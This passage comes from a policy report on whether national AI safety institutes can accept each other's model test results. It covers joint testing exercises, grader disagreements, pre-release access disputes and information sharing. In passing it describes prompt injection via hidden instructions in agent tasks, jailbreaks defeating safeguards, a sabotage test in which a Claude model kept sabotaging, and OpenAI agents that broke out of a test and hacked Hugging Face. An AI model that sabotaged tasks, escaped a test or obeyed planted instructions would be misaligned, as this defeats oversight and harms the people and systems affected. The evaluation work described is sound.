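Several members already had bilateral agreements. The US and UK institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, the US opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office on evaluation tools, and the UK formed partnerships with Canada and France. The Network added a common forum without replacing these ties.

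Officials and technical staff met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. They agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. Their mission statement mentions joint tests and, where appropriate, the sharing of results from members' own evaluations. Institutes would have to share results before they could accept each other's, but sharing alone falls well short of acceptance.

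CSIS argued at the time that the Network made economic sense, because common definitions could spare companies from proving a model "safe" by ten measures in ten places. It also thought Washington would benefit from being in the Network with the AI Office, because almost all the developers that European rules would affect were American.

Under the Trump administration, US officials kept taking part in the network but described its purpose differently. CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025, and the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on measurement that it says would help public trust and AI adoption.

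In February 2026, the members published their first points of agreement on automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the American aims as practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Britain and the United States can probably agree on how to count solved tasks despite their different aims, but they would find it harder to agree on which results a foreign regulator should see. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026.

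In its public statements since 2024, the Network has committed its members to improving methods and sharing knowledge, but not to accepting each other's results. It does not accredit testers, set thresholds for acceptable risk or approve models, and has never claimed to. The British announcement refers to "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring AI, where "recognised" describes the methods, not the test results.

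Few members could make companies follow a common method, whereas the founders of ICH could. The AI Office could do so to some extent for general-purpose models, and the South Korean government could to a lesser extent. CAISI and the UK institute, which started the institute model, would have to ask companies to cooperate.

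## Whether institutes get the same result from the same model

The Network's members have tried to develop a common method by testing the same models together, and they published joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. These three exercises are the best evidence on the second of the five conditions for recognition, that testers get comparable results. The members designed them to improve methods and warned readers not to use the scores to judge whether a model is safe.

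The last column of the table follows Adan and colleagues.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, cyberattack tasks | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK |
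| Third, July 2025 | Anonymized models, mostly open | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, cyberattack tasks | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office |

### School mathematics

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download and run. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the work. The staff knew that their public tests were probably too easy to separate strong models, but used them anyway to learn how to test together.

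GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. The US, UK and Singapore teams set it up in nearly the same way. Each showed the model eight solved examples and told it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. The model still scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8 percent in the UK's and 96.4 percent in the US's.

The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could write and the code that picks out its final answer. The limit can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer, and the code can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. After the teams aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, slightly more than their two margins of error added together.

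This gives some support to recognition, because the gap of more than six points turned out to be a technical fault that experts could repair within weeks. But they looked for the fault because they had two other scores to compare, and they found it because they could see each other's code and full logs. If Singapore had tested alone and sent its score of 89.9 abroad, a foreign regulator would have had little reason to question it.

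### One model on both sides of a threshold

SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about short passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the text, so the test also shows how often a model makes something up. The teams used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the words in the model's answer that belong there) and recall R (the share of the words in the correct answer that the model gave):

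F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "tenth century" and the model answers "early tenth century", then precision (P) is 2/3, recall (R) is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The teams reported the average F1 on a scale of 100. This time they deliberately wrote their prompts differently to see how much that affected the results.

| Institute | Solved examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
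|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

If a country required extra safeguards for any model scoring 80 or more on this test, the American result would trigger the requirement, and the British and Singaporean results would not. Whether the developer had to add safeguards would depend on which institute had tested the model, although none of the three had made a mistake.

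The margins of error are less than half a point, but they only describe how much a score would vary by chance if the same team repeated its own test. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, and the British and Singaporean scores were 4.2 points apart even though both teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

Which score a regulator should use depends on what it wants to know. A hospital that plans to give a model plain instructions would probably learn more from the British score. For a dangerous skill, the highest sound score matters most, since a lower one may only reflect weaker elicitation. A regulator could therefore accept a foreign institute's high score fairly safely, but it would have reason to test again after a low one. That is awkward for companies, which would most like other countries to recognize their low scores on dangerous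 skills.

Counting only the highest score would also reward excessive tuning. The American team spent extra time fitting its prompts to SQuAD. This is safe only if testers tune on one set of questions and report scores on another, as the Network now advises.

The three institutes reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies instead of settling on one correct prompt. They also discussed having teams register their experiments in advance and agree on how to report negative results. A government that wanted a threshold at 80 could write the prompting method, or a minimum amount of elicitation, into the rule, but the rule might then measure paperwork, as the Common Criteria's assurance levels did.

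### Ten languages and their graders

In the pilot, the American team also gave Llama a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written its worked examples in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and they involved native speakers in the second exercise.

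*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part of that exercise. The testers started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and nonviolent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Members translated them, in some cases only partly, into nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore then tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with the prompts in all ten languages. A third model graded each response as acceptable or not, and staff from the institutes graded the responses again in languages they knew.

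Human graders judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 percent. Both models were usually somewhat safer in English. Most of the results come from a single run, although repeated runs in English and Japanese had been fairly consistent.

The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9 percent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The automated grader often missed responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one French example, the model refused to reveal a password but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The grader marked this as keeping the secret.

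Canadian staff graded the Farsi and Cantonese responses. They found that the automated grader could judge the same story differently in two languages. It flagged a Farsi ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but not the English version, whose hero is called Caleb.

Human graders also introduced differences. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested anything for a Canadian grader. The same grader accepted a response that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure because the shared instructions allowed such responses if they included a warning, though the grader thought the instructions were questionable.

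An institute that accepted a foreign result of this kind would also be accepting the other country's law and its sense of what is harmful. It could check the result with little effort by having its own staff regrade a sample of the responses.

The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarizes. The British institute ran Mistral Large on a public test called Cybench and on a much larger French one, with ten attempts at each task. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand, and they found that this saved time reconciling results. But since one institute ran both tests, the exercise gave little evidence on whether separate teams would get the same scores.

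### Agents and fraud

The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the results. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for actions such as sending email or transferring money. Model A was larger and closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download it, and Model B was smaller and open. There were three kinds of task, each with its own definition of a pass:

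- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opens contains a hidden malicious instruction. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
- The user asks for something harmless that the agent could easily do unsafely, such as posting a set of notes of which one contains a password. The agent passes if it avoids the harm or asks for clarification.

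Model A passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages. Model B passed about 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35 percent.

These numbers are hard to compare even with each other, because a pass depends on skill as well as safety. An agent fails if it leaks a password, but it also fails if it tries to do a harmless task and cannot work the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Lack of skill can also make an agent look safer. The Canadian staff found that hidden instructions hijacked the agents less often in Farsi than in English, and thought this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. The French staff thought a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended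 reporting each kind of task separately.

The sample is also small. For a pass rate of 46 percent on 156 tasks, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 4 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 8 points either side. The two institutes also report slightly different results for the same English runs. The Canadian staff give Model A's pass rate as 57.1 percent and the French staff as 60 percent, possibly because they handled unscorable tasks differently.

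Two other models acted as graders. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed with the human graders on about 23 percent of tasks on average and the other on about 28 percent. The highest rates for a single language were 36 and 41 percent. The automated graders classed one task as harmless even though it told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts.

Automated and human graders disagreed on 23 percent of the 156 tasks, or about 36. If the disagreements all went in one direction, the pass rate would be off by 23 points, but if they split evenly, it would be correct despite the misjudged tasks. The automated graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so an institute could not apply a correction that another had worked out in French to its own language.

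The members checked some of the human grades across institutes. Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's grading of the English responses.

### Break-in tasks and faulty test environments

In the cybersecurity part of the International Network's third joint testing exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two open models, Model E and Model F. This gave the AI Office, the EU's regulator, direct experience of testing agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) presents the work as a contribution of technical expertise.

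The models attempted "capture the flag" tasks, in which a player breaks into a system or cracks a code to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The three institutes first ran both tests with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task. Each institute then changed different settings while holding the rest constant. Their staff and colleagues from Canada, Kenya and South Korea analyzed the results.

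They used a multilevel statistical model, which separates the effect of a setting from the difficulty of the individual tasks. The choice of test had the largest effect, because Cybench was much harder for both models. Rewording the prompts or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, although in the pilot, different prompts had changed a reading score by more than nine points. Testers apparently cannot know in advance which settings will matter, and the members now advise them to try several on a few tasks before the full run. In its report AI 800-3, NIST has since applied similar statistical models to the scores of 22 frontier AI models and found that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

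Temperature did have a clear effect. In the statistical analysis, Model E got worse as the testers raised it, and Model F hardly changed. But the list of key findings in the same report reverses the two models, and UK AISI's published summary repeats that version. Several separate parts of the analysis point to Model E, so the labels in the list were probably swapped. The mistake does no harm in an exercise on method, but an institute abroad that relied only on the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

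Results also depend on how testers combine repeated attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so on 39. Testers can report the average success rate, or they can count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@10. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on each attempt, its expected average score is 20 percent, but its expected pass@10 score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Two institutes with identical logs could report either number. Pass@10 is closer to the success rate of an attacker who can retry as often as necessary.

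The testers also found faults in the test environment. In one Intercode task, four of the ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". In another, the agent could not download a file that an ordinary web browser could open. The staff searched the logs for phrases that indicate such faults, and found these phrases in 40 percent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 percent of Model E's.

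These faults could have changed which model looked better. In one set of baseline runs, Model F solved 56.5 percent of Intercode attempts and Model E solved 67.5 percent. If every fault had caused the failure in which it appeared, repairing them would have added about 17 points to Model F's score and 4 to Model E's, putting Model F slightly ahead. Those gains are upper limits, because the models could still solve the tasks in other ways and a keyword search also finds faults that did no damage. Still, an institute that received only the two scores could not tell that the order was in doubt.

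The agents solved almost no more tasks when the limit on how much text they could process was doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of text). Model E often reached the limit, but mainly because it kept repeating plans that had already failed. The members cautioned that a low limit could still hide the skill of more capable models.

### Who has compared scores with whom

The official participant lists for the second and third exercises include no US body. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants in the second exercise, none of them from the United States. American staff did give input on that exercise's cybersecurity results, and the third exercise used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. But Adan and colleagues record no American participation in the third exercise,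 and they found no later exercise that the Network had published.

In the Network's exercises, the US and UK institutes last compared their own scores for the same model in November 2024, on school mathematics and reading comprehension. Other governments would probably most want to use these two institutes' results.

Like Kenya, Canada has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Canada is a rich country with a funded institute, so money alone does not explain the pattern, and public records do not show whether either country chose its role. Canadian and Kenyan staff have shown that they can criticize a test, as staff at a receiving institute must be able to do.

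None of the three exercises used an unreleased frontier model. The members chose models they could all obtain, so the exercises did not test whether a developer would give several institutes the same access.

### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which appear with five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several of the points address problems from the exercises. Testers should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance, and choose prompts to match. They should read transcripts to look for faults, even when they are short of staff, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The remaining points are that testers should state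 their purpose before they begin, describe each test separately in the report, and write headline findings that policymakers can understand.

Two institutes could follow all eight points and still report scores of 73.3 and 82.7 for the same model. Following the points would let a reader see why the scores differ. That is enough for reliance but not for mutual recognition, because the receiving institute would still have to decide which score to use.

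By July 2026, members had published papers on three of the open questions, according to UK AISI. Canada's institute wrote about what testers should disclose. Singapore's institute considered how to test a model together with the software around it. France's INESIA advised testers with limited resources to ask first which decision their work will inform, and which results would change that decision.

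That left two questions that matter for recognition. The first is how flexible a template for test reports should be, on which the members disagreed. Medicines regulators found a common format useful long before they agreed on how to evaluate its contents, so a fixed template might be worth having even if it suited some tests poorly. The second is whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured skill could lead to real harm. Without one, a foreign ministry told that a model solved 14 of 40 break-in tasks cannot easily tell why that matters.

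The members' guidance of July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turns some of the eight points into instructions. It builds on a CAISI draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST opened to public comment from January to March 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Americans thus had a large influence on the Network's common method, although they had stopped running tests with the other members. In response to the draft, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to treat a model's reliability as a goal of testing alongside its accuracy. Reliability matters because models solved some Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

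Much of the guidance concerns records. NAAIMES asks testers to record the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the test code and all settings, and to keep complete logs of the tested model and any automated grader. It also asks them to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. An inspection modeled on good laboratory practice would need these records.

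One instruction is for testers to compare their first results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large differences, so that they don't test a degraded copy of the model. This would probably have caught a fault like Singapore's. But if testers keep adjusting until they match the developer's number, their result is no longer an independent check on it.

The guidance could also have some legal use in Europe. NAAIMES points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies' model evaluations to have internal validity (the test measures what it claims to, without set-up errors), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. An outside tester who followed the Network's method would have much of the evidence needed to show reproducibility.

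### What the guidance leaves out

Besides covering only tests that software grades, the July guidance assumes that the tester uses an existing set of questions. The members explicitly left out the following:

- tests of agents
- safeguard tests
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and without it
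- assessments by experts of whether a model can do specialized work at a professional level
- the design of new tests
- the interpretation of results

The common method covers the knowledge and reasoning questions that testers often ask first, but it leaves most frontier safety testing to each institute's own methods. That includes most of the tests governments would want before accepting a foreign judgment on a frontier model. Agent tests are needed to find out whether a model can break into a network. Uplift studies and expert assessment are needed to find out whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon, though automated biology questions can serve as a first screen. Safeguard tests examine whether the model's protections would hold, and propensity tests examine whether it would act against its user's wishes.

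The gap is smaller in practice than it looks from the list. NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also apply to agent tests, and the members tried out safeguard and agent tests together in the second and third exercises. But the guidance does not settle some questions those exercises raised, such as whether an agent passes if it starts a harmful task and then stops to ask a question. Human graders usually recorded this as a failure, while some automated graders recorded a pass.

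The Network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results. It ends with how to run and debug a test, while NIST's draft has a section on analyzing and reporting results. The Network's document therefore gives no guidance on how a government should weigh a high score from one institute against a low one from another. The members have said that their next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

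## Who gets access to models before release

The Network's joint exercises used models that several institutes could obtain without special permission. An institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release. In September 2026 it emerged that British testers of American models might also need the US government's consent.

### Access by agreement

The UK and US institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with the US institute in 2024, and updated versions of both were still in effect in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

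Testers usually get a remote connection to a nearly finished model for a limited time. They send it prompts or let it work as an agent in their own test environment. The company keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own computers.

How much the testers learn depends on what else the company gives them. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, testers with ordinary access cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it. Testing a version that the developer has trained not to refuse would show which. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, predicts that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

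The company normally hears the findings first, and the public may hear little. A foreign institute without its own agreement with the company knows roughly as much as the public, unless the institute that ran the test shares more.

### Joint tests by the UK and US institutes

The UK and US agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and transfer expert staff, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

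The two institutes published joint reports that November on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in December on OpenAI's o1. They had access to both models before release. Both times they looked at the same broad subjects (biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development) and compared the model with earlier ones. In the first report, they also found that publicly known jailbreaks routinely got past the model's built-in safeguards.

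However, each institute ran its own tests. In the cyberattack tests, the American team used public tasks and the British team mostly used tasks it had developed privately, so their scores did not measure the same thing. In their reports, the institutes called the findings preliminary and did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

The companies saved little because they still had to support two teams. The institutes gained experience working on the same unreleased model under the same deadline, much as FDA staff gained experience by watching European audits before relying on European reports.

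In 2025 the institutes divided their work more clearly when testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's account that September, CAISI looked for security flaws and found two that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers focused on the safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, versions of the model that did not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of its safety monitor.

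Dividing the work this way could lead to recognition if each government relied on the other's half. But both institutes reported to the company, and the company acted on the findings.

### The request of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the White House was helping to decide who could use the most capable American models. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI said on 26 June that it was complying, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

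The government also put temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models that month, which kept foreign users from using either. In July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organizations could use the companies' restricted models, although the White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The review process that officials settled on in August applied only to "closed" models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). British testers can download open models themselves once they are released.

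On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and made it available only to approved American organizations. It did not give the model to the UK institute beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). That week the institute did test OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI itself rated "critical" for cybersecurity, so a model's skill at cyberattacks did not automatically keep it from the institute.

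Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

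A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding flaws in software, because its first users can repair their own networks before others learn about the flaws. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The British test of Astra fits such a policy only if US agencies had finished with the model first.

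Anthropic appears to have complied. The company said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

It is less clear what happened with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats them as covered by the request, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. The institute could at least test a publicly available model after launch, though too late to influence the release, but it did not have that option with Mythos 5.1.

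### British reactions and the reversal

Before Politico's story, Britain's Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to the model.

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British concern that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

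On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), responded to an incident in July in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the Telegraph credited Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying and said the institute could again see unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times.

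Narayan was due to say in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Trump had just presided over an accord that would largely let them do so. The two governments had resolved their dispute over access without agreeing on how to regulate the companies.

The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament on 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). An MP had asked whether the government had talked to Washington about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. Elmore's answer supports the Telegraph's account, though he gave no terms and did not mention the September request.

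### What allies could rely on

Britain had nearly every advantage a foreign tester could have. It runs what Bloomberg called the best-funded government AI body in the world, it is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, and the two countries' institutes had agreed in writing to share access to models. None of this prevented the request. A different part of the US government from the US institute, with different priorities, decided who saw the models.

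Asking for an American test first is compatible with recognition, which also starts with a test by the home institute. But the official justified the request by citing the security of American systems, and did not promise to send London the results. CBS News reported that month that the White House had not published the framework for its own tests. While the request stood, British officials could not run their own test before release or learn from public sources what the American testers were measuring.

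The quick reversal is encouraging for people who think allied governments can sort out such problems without a treaty. But Britain had something to offer, since American companies had used its institute's findings to fix their products, and a minister could raise the matter directly. A less well-connected government would have struggled to do the same.

The way it happened is less encouraging, because the administration withdrew an informal request as informally as it had made it, and either government could face the same dispute over the next model. Under the revised medicines annex, a side that suspends a foreign inspectorate must at least give its reasons in writing. An institute that had closed its own testing program to rely on American tests would have had no comparable protection, and rebuilding a testing team takes much longer than 17 days. The UK institute therefore has good reason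 to keep running its own tests, even if it comes to trust its American counterpart's work completely.

### Methods, scores and transcripts

Access to the model meets only half of the third condition, because an institute that wants to use another's result also needs the evidence behind it. The institute that holds the evidence has reasons to be careful about sharing it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what those two institutes should give to the Network.

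Thurnherr asks whether information that would be useful to share may contain sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance other developers' research or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information. If an answer is unclear, they should decide case by case. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally.

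| Information | Thurnherr's advice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards, and software for running tests, such as the UK's Inspect | Share by default | Low |
| Detailed methods, including tasks and ways of eliciting dangerous skills | Case by case | A leak could help someone else draw out the same skills |
| Results of tests before release, sent after release | Case by case | Developers may object, especially to detailed results |
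| The same results, sent before release | Not with the Network, perhaps with an ally | Commercial or geopolitical rivals could profit from a leak |
| Access to unreleased models, and trade secrets such as weights | Not with the Network, perhaps with an ally | Theft, and loss of the developer's cooperation |
| Detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Not with the Network, perhaps with an ally | A leak could show attackers where a company is weak |

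Developers' trust matters a lot in this scheme, because a company that learns six foreign governments have its secrets may give its home institute less access next time.

Transcripts, the full records of what a model did in a test, have no category of their own. A transcript of a successful break-in is both a result and a set of instructions, so it probably belongs with the detailed methods, or somewhere stricter. Restricting transcripts would make it harder for institutes to accept each other's tests. In the Network's pilot, staff found the fault behind Singapore's low mathematics score only because they could read each other's code and logs. Sharing these was easy because the school mathematics problems contained nothing dangerous.

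The same difficulty applies to dangerous findings. A ministry could warn its allies at fairly little risk that a new model can plan an attack on a power grid. The allies would have to take the claim on trust or ask for the transcript, which is the dangerous part to share. The institutes might get around this by keeping the logs in the country and inviting a few foreign staff to read them on site, much as regulators join each other's inspections.

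Thurnherr would let institutes share some results with the Network only after a model's release. An institute that wants to influence the release needs those results beforehand. Under this proposal, the Network could help its members understand models already on the market, while governments would have to share any earlier results bilaterally.

Thurnherr also warns that if institutes avoid all duplication by sharing their work, they may end up with a research "monoculture" in which several of them depend on the same method and nobody notices its faults. Some duplicate tests are worth running, at least until the methods are better established.

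The scheme predates the events of September 2026, but Thurnherr warned that the UK and US institutes might lose their information advantage and that the categories would need frequent revision. The UK institute nearly lost much of that advantage in a few weeks.

### The renewed UK–Canada partnership

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada announced a renewed AI security partnership, which builds on one from May 2024. It is a good example of the bilateral route because the governments say fairly specifically what they mean to exchange. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will:

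- hold regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods
- share sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", meaning those of the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States
- work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices"
- explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations

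The partnership could give Canada's institute practice it has lacked, since the Network's published exercises contain no record of it running a model. Canadian staff who worked beside British testers could learn to judge a British result even if they never repeated the test in Canada.

The announcement refers to "recognition" of security practices but does not promise that the two sides will accept each other's test results. They have agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations, and the announcement does not mention access to unreleased models. Britain may not be free to offer that access, because the most important models belong to American companies, which could object if the UK institute shared its access with a third country. The White House had also just shown how closely it watches who receives these models.

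### How drug regulators keep each other's secrets

Medicines regulators had to solve much of this problem before they could rely on one another. A US federal regulation, 21 CFR 20.89, lets the FDA give a foreign regulator confidential commercial information that a company has submitted. The foreign regulator must first show in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information from the public. It must also promise not to disclose it without the company's written permission or the FDA's confirmation that it is no longer confidential. The FDA must then either get the company's authorization or find that sharing would serve public health.

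Trade secrets have stronger protection, and sharing them generally requires the owner's consent. The 2012 law on inspection reports, which helped revive the medicines annex, made an exception for authorities the FDA has certified.

These terms allow regulators to discuss a drug while both are still reviewing it, the stage at which Thurnherr would keep AI test results from the Network. Regulators can do this because companies must submit their data to sell a drug, so a company that dislikes the arrangement between the FDA and the EMA cannot respond by sending the FDA less. The UK institute has the developers' information only because they choose to provide it, so it would need their permission in advance. An access agreement could, for instance, specify which foreign institutes may read the logs and when.

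The AI Office can demand information from companies, so it is better placed to copy the drug regulators, as long as the UK and US institutes count as regulators under the AI Act.

Confidentiality terms written for medicines mainly protect commercial interests. A leaked inspection report may reveal a manufacturer's trade secret to a competitor, but a leaked transcript of a model designing a cyberattack could help someone carry one out. Governments already have secure channels for such information, including the Five Eyes channels that Britain and Canada plan to use, but six of the Network's ten members are not in Five Eyes.

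## How long a test result for an AI model stays valid

Even an institute that receives every log and transcript from a foreign test learns only how the model behaved at the time. Medicines regulators worry about this much less, because a drug is a fixed substance and factory inspections help to ensure that the tablets on sale match those used in the trial. But a developer can change a frontier model after the test, and users can use it in ways the testers never tried. After its first year of testing, UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that an independent evaluation is a "snapshot" and that the science is too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

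### What can change after the test

Further training changes a model's weights and can alter anything the test measured, so the old result becomes evidence about a closely related model, not the one on sale. Closely related models can differ a lot. In one of its sabotage tests, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave this way. Scores can also change within a single version. The institute retested Mythos about a month after its first report and found further gains in cyberattack skills, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. These differences matter for the EU's Code of Practice, which lets a company skip outside testing if its new model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

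**New tools and settings.** A developer can change what a model does without changing its weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists stored memory, rules for using tools, and workflows among the components that can have this effect, and recommends testing the whole configuration that users will get. OpenAI changed two settings when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. It let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and had the system summarize old moves instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

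A test result for a model on its own is weak evidence about a product built on it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of legal research tools. Vendors advertised that the way they had built these tools kept them free of invented answers, but researchers later found invented answers in more than 17 percent of queries.

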